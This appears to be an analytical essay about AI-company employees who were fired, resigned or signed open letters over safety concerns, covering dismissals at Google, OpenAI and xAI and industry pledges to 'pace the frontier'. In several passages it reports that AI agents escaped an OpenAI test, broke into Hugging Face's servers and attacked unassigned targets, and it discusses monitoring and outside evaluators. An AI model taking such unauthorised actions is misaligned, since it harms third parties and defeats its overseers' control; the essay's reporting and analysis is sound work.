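Investigators usually begin with timing, and in most of these cases the timing looks bad for the employer. Gebru lost her job 13 days after Google told her to withdraw the paper. But timing is much weaker evidence of retaliation when the employee's job is to raise concerns. Suppose someone raises concerns at random times, once a month on average, and the company fires them for an unrelated reason. The chance that the dismissal comes within 30 days after a concern is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. For someone who raises one concern a year on average, the chance is about 8%. An executive like Beiermeister, whose job was to decide what products should not do, probably raises concerns closer to once a month than once a year.

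The timing of Kim's dismissal would be stronger evidence, if he can prove it, because presentations to the company's leaders are rarer than complaints. If he gave one a year, an unrelated dismissal would fall in the week before it by coincidence about 2% of the time. That is not the chance that xAI is innocent, because a manager who had already decided to remove someone might well do it before letting them address the leadership. The court would need to know when Ba decided to dismiss Kim and when he learned of the presentation.

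Equal treatment is a better test, and the evidence on it is strongest in Gebru's case. Several of her colleagues said that, in their experience, Google didn't normally enforce the two-week rule. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about sharing documents with outsiders, but he has offered no examples that others can check. Mitchell's treatment would need to be compared with that of employees who copied as much data but had never criticised Google. Google may know of such employees, but nobody has published a comparison.

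Google's explanations are also the least consistent. Within about two days, its managers had mentioned a resignation, an unsuitable email, a late submission and a weak literature review. All four could be true, and a dispute that lasts for weeks usually involves more than one complaint. But the late submission and the literature review only explain why Google objected to the paper, not why Gebru had to leave that day. OpenAI's explanation for dismissing Aschenbrenner has stayed much the same, which counts in its favour.

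Of the five people who lost their jobs, Gebru has the best-supported claim that her departure was connected to the concern she raised. Google traces her exit to the argument over the paper, and disputes only what the argument was about and who ended her employment. The connection is weaker for Mitchell, because she did something that many companies would punish. Aschenbrenner's case depends on what somebody said in a meeting. There is almost no evidence to test in Beiermeister's case, and the evidence in Kim's may come out in court.

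### The employers' side

Employers have a serious argument for controlling leaks. A frontier AI company holds information that rivals and foreign intelligence services want, and a few pages about a training method could save a competitor months of work, so the company can't let each employee decide what is harmless to share. It is awkward for Aschenbrenner to dispute this, because he complained in his own memo that OpenAI protected its secrets too loosely. A company that acted on the memo would probably become stricter about documents that staff sent to outsiders, including his.

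Motive is also hard to see from the outside. Security software can detect that someone is copying thousands of emails, but not whether that person is gathering evidence of discrimination or about to join a rival. If a company excused everyone who claimed a good purpose, thieves would claim one too. The colleagues whose private data Mitchell allegedly took had done nothing wrong and hadn't agreed to help her.

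Security researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish, because an early announcement can help attackers. Jones went public after about two weeks. His letter called for the product to be withdrawn and didn't explain how to exploit the flaw, so the danger was probably small. It was still not unreasonable for a lawyer to ask him to take the letter down while engineers investigated, but not telling him why is much harder to defend.

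Raising a concern can't protect someone from ever being fired, either. If it did, an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could keep their job by sending a memo about AI risk, and managers would soon distrust every such memo. The colleague who accused Beiermeister of discrimination was also using an internal channel, and OpenAI had to take that complaint seriously, whatever Beiermeister had said about adult mode.

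Companies sometimes allege more than they can show. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that it said had come from former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and the judge didn't let it try again. Both companies had expensive lawyers, whereas a researcher fired over an alleged leak may never get a judge to look at the evidence and has to rely on the employer's own investigation.

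### Where they went next

Several of these people found good positions afterwards. Gebru founded a research institute a year after leaving Google, and Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, made Kim its president the week before he sued.

Colleagues who follow these careers could reasonably conclude that people can recover from a dismissal, at least in a field short of experienced workers. That should make some of them more willing to report a hazard. But Gebru and Mitchell were already famous, and the other two had held sought-after jobs. A junior engineer in the United States on an H-1B work visa would have much more to lose from writing the same memo, because after a dismissal they would usually have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

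## Resignations and open letters that companies answered with agreement

AI companies have been much friendlier to insiders who warn about the technology in general. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Jan Leike left OpenAI and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, somebody senior at each company thanked them or said they had a point. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of competing companies signed an open letter about the speed of AI development, and two of their employers endorsed it within about a day. This fits the prediction that companies will endorse general warnings, but theory offers less guidance on whether a company that agrees will then change its behavior.

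### Hinton and Leike

Hinton did much of the early research behind modern AI and later won a Nobel prize for it. In May 2023 he left Google after a decade so that he could speak freely about risk, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He had thought that AI with general human abilities was decades away, but by then expected it sooner. He has put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%.

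Google had little to dispute, since Hinton wrote on Twitter that it had "acted very responsibly" and that he had left so he could discuss the dangers without considering how this affected the company. Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, thanked him and said the company remained committed to a responsible approach. Still, one of the most respected people in the field, who had no complaint against his employer, thought he had to quit before he could talk openly. An employee in a less secure position with the same worries would probably have kept quiet.

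Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, resigned in May 2024. They had led the company's superalignment team, where Leopold Aschenbrenner had also worked. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, to be used over four years. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to that amount.

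Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he was very sad to see Leike leave and that "he's right we have a lot more to do". In a longer message, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended OpenAI's safety record but didn't say whether the team had received its 20%, the part of the complaint that OpenAI could most easily have answered with a number.

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team that month and moved its members to other research groups. In October 2024 it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. It has denied disbanding a fourth group, the Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm.

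Safety researchers may see more and have more influence if they are spread among the people who build the models. But spreading them out also makes promises harder to check. A journalist can ask whether one team received a fifth of the computing power. Once that team's work is scattered across the company, managers can decide what counts as safety research, and the figure becomes nearly meaningless.

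Leike joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, within weeks. OpenAI lost a critic who cared a great deal about its safety work, as Hirschman would have expected where exit is easy.

### The staff letter on military use

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse the same demands. The signatories argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against one another, a tactic that works only while none of them knows what the others will do.

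Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. On 27 February the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After critics, including employees, questioned the wording, OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance, and Altman conceded that the company had rushed.

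How well OpenAI honoured its agreement with the letter depends on what the signatories wanted. If they mainly wanted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, they got contract terms on both, which became somewhat stronger under pressure. If they wanted the companies to hold out together, they failed, because OpenAI took the business while the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing it. Altman could endorse the principle on Thursday without giving anything up, but on Friday endorsing it would have meant turning down a contract.

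### *Pacing the Frontier*

The 28 July letter asked less of employers. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

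The signatories asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that reproduces the letter, thinks this distinction explains why so many people signed. An employee could sign without believing it was time to slow down or holding any particular view about extinction.

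A copy of the list of names saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz reprints a rough breakdown by Andrew Trask, who counted the names on the letter's website on the first evening and compared them with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
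|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Google's share is probably too high. The company employs far more than 10,000 people, so the staff figure must exclude most of them, but at least one signatory came from its cloud business. Another 62 signatories worked at Meta. Mowshowitz found xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously absent.

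An unusual number of senior people signed. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; the chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI dissolved it, also signed, as did a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic.

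OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. The letter was easy to endorse because it addressed the government, set no deadline and would not have changed either company's immediate plans.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the signatories had softened their warning. He compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or large chance of collapsing, and open their joint statement by saying the bridge could greatly improve commutes. Mowshowitz partly agrees but replies that a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures, which is almost certainly true.

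Some signatories added blunter comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Both commented under their own names on a letter that OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed and the company had praised.

Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) stayed anonymous, even though the letter asked little of their employers and many of their bosses had signed it. This suggests that executives' signatures don't fully reassure everyone who works under them, though some signatories may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers or may just dislike publicity.

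### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

One of the names on the July list was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning, in seven posts that made these claims:

- Neither company was acting responsibly. Both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", meaning AI far more capable than people that improves its own design.
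- The two companies had different faults. OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but thought no rival would be as careful as they were, and so felt they had to get there first.
- People building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Executives said so privately and chose milder words for the press.
- A private company should not start the final stage of this race on its own authority. Preventing that might take costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

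Coxon also urged other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions" instead of quietly carrying on with their work. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it inadequate for the pressure the companies were under.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This is a good answer to the suspicion that his resignation was a publicity stunt for the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too, and a backlash against the industry would make those shares worth less.

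He knew less about Anthropic than the phrase "three years at both" suggests. He told Axios he had been there four months, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), an essay by a software blogger, cites a report that he joined only in July. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it eventually would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His warning was therefore mostly a forecast based on the mood and incentives he had observed, and it contained no test result or secret that Anthropic could accuse him of leaking.

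Within days Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. Leike's, which made a similar point, had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about one million. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's post spread further simply because its argument was better, and notes that American opinion had turned against data centres over the preceding months. He adds that beliefs can spread because people keep hearing them, whether or not they are true; the view count is therefore weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

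### Colleagues who agreed while still employed

His colleagues' responses are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably pursue what people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one.

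Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

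They confirmed Coxon's description of what people inside the company believe, but none of them could verify a 10% risk of extinction, which is a personal judgement. Their agreement doesn't look much like people abandoning a position they had only pretended to hold, although it has been described as a preference cascade of that kind. Hubinger had already signed the July letter, and he was still defending his employer's intentions.

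Hubinger's statement partly contradicts the prediction that companies endorse forecasts and punish specific claims. Most of what he wrote applied to the whole industry, but "we do not yet have a plan" was about Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public. Nobody has reported that Anthropic disciplined him, Marks or Benton. Colleagues could reasonably conclude that they too may publicly criticise the company's readiness for superintelligence. They learned less about what would happen to someone who said a particular model had failed a particular test.

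Anthropic's official reply was much blander. According to paddo, the company told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Huamani (2026) reports that shortly before the resignation, Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets, though Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

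### Amodei's answer

On 13 September, Amodei told CNN "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. The same day, CBS News published an interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), in which he said "For too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI. That nearly confirms Coxon's complaint about what executives tell the press.

A day earlier, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test had also worked together and attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers within six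 to twelve months.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Today's models, he argued, go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He thought slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities and researchers used that time well.

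His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of this may be illegal without government help, because competitors generally can't agree to hold back their products.
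3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

The first step could also help insiders. An engineer who doesn't trust a manager to pass on a bad test result could tell an independent evaluator a few desks away, without leaking anything. How safe that felt would depend on whether the company treated talking to an evaluator as ordinary work.

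Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon resigned, but Coxon probably affected its reception more than its contents. Amodei had signed the July letter, and his essay gives two reasons, neither of which is the resignation. Two days before Coxon's posts, Pachocki had published his own essay favouring voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's proposal. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) correctly describes the executives' calls as following Coxon's warnings, but that order does not show that the warnings caused them.

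### Coxon's testimony

On 5 October Coxon appeared before the New York City Council with Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Coxon said he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. He told the council that AI companies still moved fast and fixed things later, as start-ups do. He said this works for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built.

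His testimony was harsher than his interview with Axios a month before, when he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Both statements can be true, since a company can have a hurried culture without yet having skipped an important step. But the testimony would have been more persuasive if he had given an example.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent representatives, who told the council that AI was already improving daily life and that their companies were focused on safety. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of them could put a number on the worst-case risk. Anthropic's witness was Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. His colleague Hubinger had offered a number, unprompted, four weeks earlier. A company can't be expected to adopt one employee's guess as its official estimate,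 but the contrast shows that employees can speak candidly without committing the company to much.

Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, said that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard" and invited others to come forward, confidentially if they preferred (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). A city council can do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco, so she was mainly offering to listen.

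### What changed after the agreement

The July endorsements seem to have changed little. On 28 August, exactly a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than its best public one. This broke no promise, because the letter, signed by 330 OpenAI employees, had asked only for tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training over the summer, but they did so to investigate incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. Altman said that the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI's pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

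Amodei's essay led to further changes at Anthropic. By November, outside evaluators had begun working inside the company. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for research that makes AI more capable.

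| What Coxon called for | What had followed by early December |
|---|---|
| Costly steps, possibly a temporary ban on improving models | Anthropic delayed one training run. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" |
| An end to private companies deciding this alone | Anthropic let evaluators in and proposed a law with speed limits on self-improving AI. It still sets its own pace |
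| Researchers demanding different conditions | Several colleagues agreed with him publicly. The companies have not reported a wave of resignations |

Anthropic therefore did more than agree with Coxon, giving up some secrecy and some time before any law required it to. These steps went in the direction he wanted, but Anthropic did not accept his main point, that a company in a race should not set its own pace. The federal government has not taken over that decision either. Izaguirre describes the agreement President Trump signed in late September as voluntary steps that largely let the companies police themselves.

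The delay's effect was also small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, each day that Anthropic waits postpones them by one to two hours. It would take more than 120 such delays to gain the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

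A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so its next model may start from better methods in January, and no rival has to wait for it. But nobody can measure such an effect directly, and the forecasters want a much larger slowdown, which gives them some reason to find this one unimpressive. The security work done in those six weeks could also make the model safer without postponing anything, and the estimate of two to three days doesn't include that benefit.

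Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that the training run would otherwise have started in November or early December. Large training runs get delayed for many reasons, such as late chips or unfinished code. The embedded evaluators could settle this if they have seen the earlier schedule and are free to discuss it.

### Whether agreement is cheap

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that Anthropic's warnings of existential risk serve as marketing, because a firm that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, may be sincere, but objects that the company was winning the race when he proposed regulating its speed, and a slowdown benefits whoever is ahead.

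The marketing theory explains the general warnings better than it explains Hubinger's statement. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public in June, and was reportedly hoping for a valuation approaching $2 trillion. It is hard to see how hearing from the head of alignment science that the company had no plan for controlling what it hoped to build would tempt an investor. Another reason for candour is that companies selling shares must disclose serious risks to buyers. Executives who had denied those risks in September would have had trouble explaining why the prospectus disclosed them.

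Recruitment is a more convincing motive, because Amodei describes it himself. In his November essay he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Other companies then take more interest in that practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". If safety-minded researchers are scarce and choose their employer partly for such practices, attacking Coxon publicly would have made them harder to hire. The agreement may still be sincere, but outsiders can't infer that from the agreement alone, since an insincere company with the same need for staff would have said much the same thing.

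The companies defend themselves by saying that none of them can slow down alone. Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. As a made-up example, suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3.

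In this situation, an executive can agree with all of Coxon's warning and keep going without being a hypocrite, because agreeing with it doesn't change the company's incentives. An enforceable agreement to slow down would change them, but it needs a way to detect cheating. Embedded evaluators are the most important part of Amodei's essay because a company's promise to slow down isn't credible unless others can check whether it has.

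But the numbers in the example only fit an all-or-nothing slowdown, and a company with a lead can slow down a little and keep most of it. If Anthropic were three months ahead and delayed by six weeks, it would lose half its lead and none of its existing products. It made such a delay in November, so it can't also claim that a company can't slow down at all unless its competitors do. A fairer defence is that a company can slow down alone but gains very little safety by doing so, and the estimate of two to three days supports that.

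The example also assumes that the companies want to escape the race. Coxon gave a less flattering account of Anthropic, saying that its staff think they are the most responsible people in the field and so would rather win than have nobody win. Amodei's essays contain a version of this belief, arguing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards safer practices when it is in the lead. He may be right about both, but someone who holds those beliefs has a reason to keep racing even when a rival offers to stop. An employee who disagrees with those beliefs will get little satisfaction from hearing that the chief executive shares their fears.

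## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Outside evaluators can check an AI company's promises only if insiders tell them things the public doesn't know. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside every leading AI company, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also give them more access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Within three weeks, OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff, and two of them say managers objected to how they had talked to evaluators. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

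### The Hugging Face investigation

The AI agents whose escape OpenAI disclosed in July had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI then let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. Their report, published in late August, described the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. The report called the investigation "brief", and many people in AI safety wanted evaluators to have more access in future.

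Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. Korbak was METR's technical contact, so his job was to talk to outsiders about one of the company's most embarrassing failures. Balesni also did what the researchers call "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to ensure that people can monitor its models closely enough to catch them misbehaving. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. By the researchers' account, she coined "pacing", the central term in the July open letter that OpenAI endorsed.

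On 1 September, the month before the dismissals, the news site The Information published an article about concerns that OpenAI's latest Astra model would be hard to monitor. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the three researchers deny leaking those concerns. However, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes them as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

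### What each says OpenAI told them

All three published their versions on X on 8 October.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
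| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't complete her request to remove it |

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when, no other reason, and nothing in writing.

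In her answer, Wang explained why she could open the inbox, but she didn't say whether she opened it after the recruiting work ended or, if so, why. Most employers would take it seriously if she had read an executive's messages out of curiosity. If OpenAI found only that she still had access, the company was mostly at fault. Her request to the IT department should be easy to find if she made it in writing.

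The accusations also differ, so OpenAI could be right about one researcher and wrong about another. By Wang's account, for example, the accusation against her has nothing to do with evaluators. These differences are easy to forget because the three wrote together and the company answers them together.

### What they asked OpenAI to do

Their joint letter runs to four pages. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It contains three main requests:

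- Preserve people's ability to monitor the company's most advanced models.
- Keep the commitment to place outside safety evaluators inside the company.
- Support open discussion between OpenAI's safety researchers and those elsewhere.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators much narrower access. They also wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before.

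They were blunter in their separate posts. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang warned remaining employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, to The Wall Street Journal on 1 October, OpenAI accused the three of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*, 2026). On 9 October the company answered the letter on X, saying that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Chan quotes the company as denying that the firings were "about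 safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Fortune, which published Forlini's article, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. If these statements are accurate, Korbak's account of his dismissal is incomplete, though perhaps only because nobody told him the rest.

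OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo from a research leader it didn't name. The company said the leader had sent the memo to staff on 7 October, the day before the three researchers went public. The leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI endorsed the recommendations within about a week of firing the people who made them. The endorsement committed the company to little that was new, because Altman had already promised evaluators more access and the company already had commitments on monitoring. But the memo may still help remaining staff, who can quote it if managers later try to narrow METR's role.

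The memo's denial doesn't fully address Korbak's complaint. He says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, and someone can communicate badly, or in a way that annoys executives, without raising a concern. His statement and the memo's could therefore both be literally true. The memo would do little to reassure a colleague wondering how frank to be with an evaluator.

### The Signal chats

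A more specific explanation emerged later in October. OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood at the time, on the encrypted messaging app Signal, with messages set to delete automatically. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

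This makes OpenAI's position easier to understand. A model's design is a secret a rival would want, and the company can't inspect messages that no longer exist. Redwood had permission to see OpenAI's records on the Hugging Face break-in, but that wouldn't automatically cover private chats about other subjects.

Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking if many innocent people also use them. As a made-up example, suppose OpenAI initially put the chance that a given researcher had leaked at 10%, and that 90% of leakers would turn on the setting. If half of innocent researchers also turn it on, finding it raises the chance of a leak to only about 17%. If just 5% of them do, the chance rises to 67%. OpenAI could estimate this share by checking how many of its other staff, including executives, use the setting.

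The deleted messages might also have cleared the researchers, who can no longer show what they wrote. Greenblatt could describe the chats from memory, but OpenAI would have little reason to consider him neutral.

Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Managers who had just been through that would probably react harshly to any sign of secrecy. This counts in OpenAI's favour on motive, because the company could have overreacted to a security scare without wanting to punish criticism. OpenAI may also have judged old habits by a new, stricter standard.

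### Applying the tests for pretext

OpenAI knew that Korbak talked to METR, because that was his assignment. The dismissals came about a month after METR's report and the article in The Information, and soon after Altman's promise and the engineer's arrest. These dates are consistent with managers being angry about the report, looking for a journalist's source, or tightening security. As with Beiermeister, timing is weak evidence of why someone was dismissed when their job is to raise concerns.

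The useful comparison is with employees who broke the same rules but had never argued about safety. OpenAI's defense would be strong if it had fired a salesperson for keeping access to an inbox, or an engineer for deleting chats with someone at another company. If it normally sent such employees a reminder, there would be a much better case that the rule violations were a pretext for firing the researchers.

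Whether the misconduct happened may have a different answer for each person. Server logs could show when Wang opened the inbox, and METR presumably still has many of Korbak's messages. Balesni's case depends on what he sent and how well he had edited it. The researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. If that is true, he was trying to follow the rules, but he may still have missed some.

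A thorough investigation would normally tell each person the specific allegations and hear their response. According to the researchers, OpenAI was vague with two of them even when it dismissed them. A company that fears a leak has good reason to cut off access immediately and may not want to describe a secret in a letter, but OpenAI could have given written reasons later. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

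In public, OpenAI has consistently attributed the firings to the handling of sensitive information. Its first statement also mentioned "accessing" information, a week before Wang revealed the email allegation, so OpenAI probably did not invent that allegation to answer the letter. The company has been less consistent about METR. Forlini found that OpenAI did not link the firings to its communication with METR, while Korbak says that communication was the only reason he heard. OpenAI also told NPR that the mishandling went "beyond" work with an evaluator, which implied that some of it involved that work.

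The claim that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext is plausible but unproven. OpenAI's conduct is hardest to defend in how it treated the three researchers as they left. The researchers, for their part, would find the allegation about the executive's email hardest to dismiss. Real breaches and irritation with the researchers may both have contributed to the dismissals. Many whistleblower statutes would treat a dismissal with such mixed motives as retaliation, but California's law may or may not cover these three.

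### Evidence that would help

By the end of October the public argument still rested mostly on posts, press statements and anonymous sources. These records would do much more to settle it:

- The information policy in force at the time, and any written instructions that Korbak received about METR.
- The investigation report, with the date it began. An investigation that started before the Hugging Face report would be hard to explain as revenge for it.
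- Notes from the exit meetings, which would show whether managers cited METR.
- The messages that survive, including METR's copies.
- Access logs for the executive's inbox and Wang's request to IT.
- The names of the people who recommended the dismissals, and whether they had argued against letting evaluators in.
- Past penalties for similar breaches by staff outside the safety team.

OpenAI holds most of these records and may have fair reasons to withhold some, such as the privacy of the executive whose email is involved. It could let an outside lawyer whom staff trust read them and publish a conclusion that leaves out confidential details.

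METR could answer some of the questions about Korbak, but it declined to comment to NPR. It may have owed OpenAI confidentiality. It also needs the company's cooperation to do its work, so an employee who gets into trouble for talking to an evaluator can't count on the evaluator to speak up for them.

### Why staff who work with evaluators are exposed

Most employees can protect themselves from an accusation of leaking by telling outsiders nothing, but someone assigned to work with an evaluator can't. METR might ask why an agent ignored an instruction, and an honest answer could depend on how OpenAI trained the model, which may be secret. The employee has to guess whether METR's permission covers that detail. Refusing to answer may lead METR to the wrong conclusion about a dangerous system, but a manager who sees the answer months later may call it a breach.

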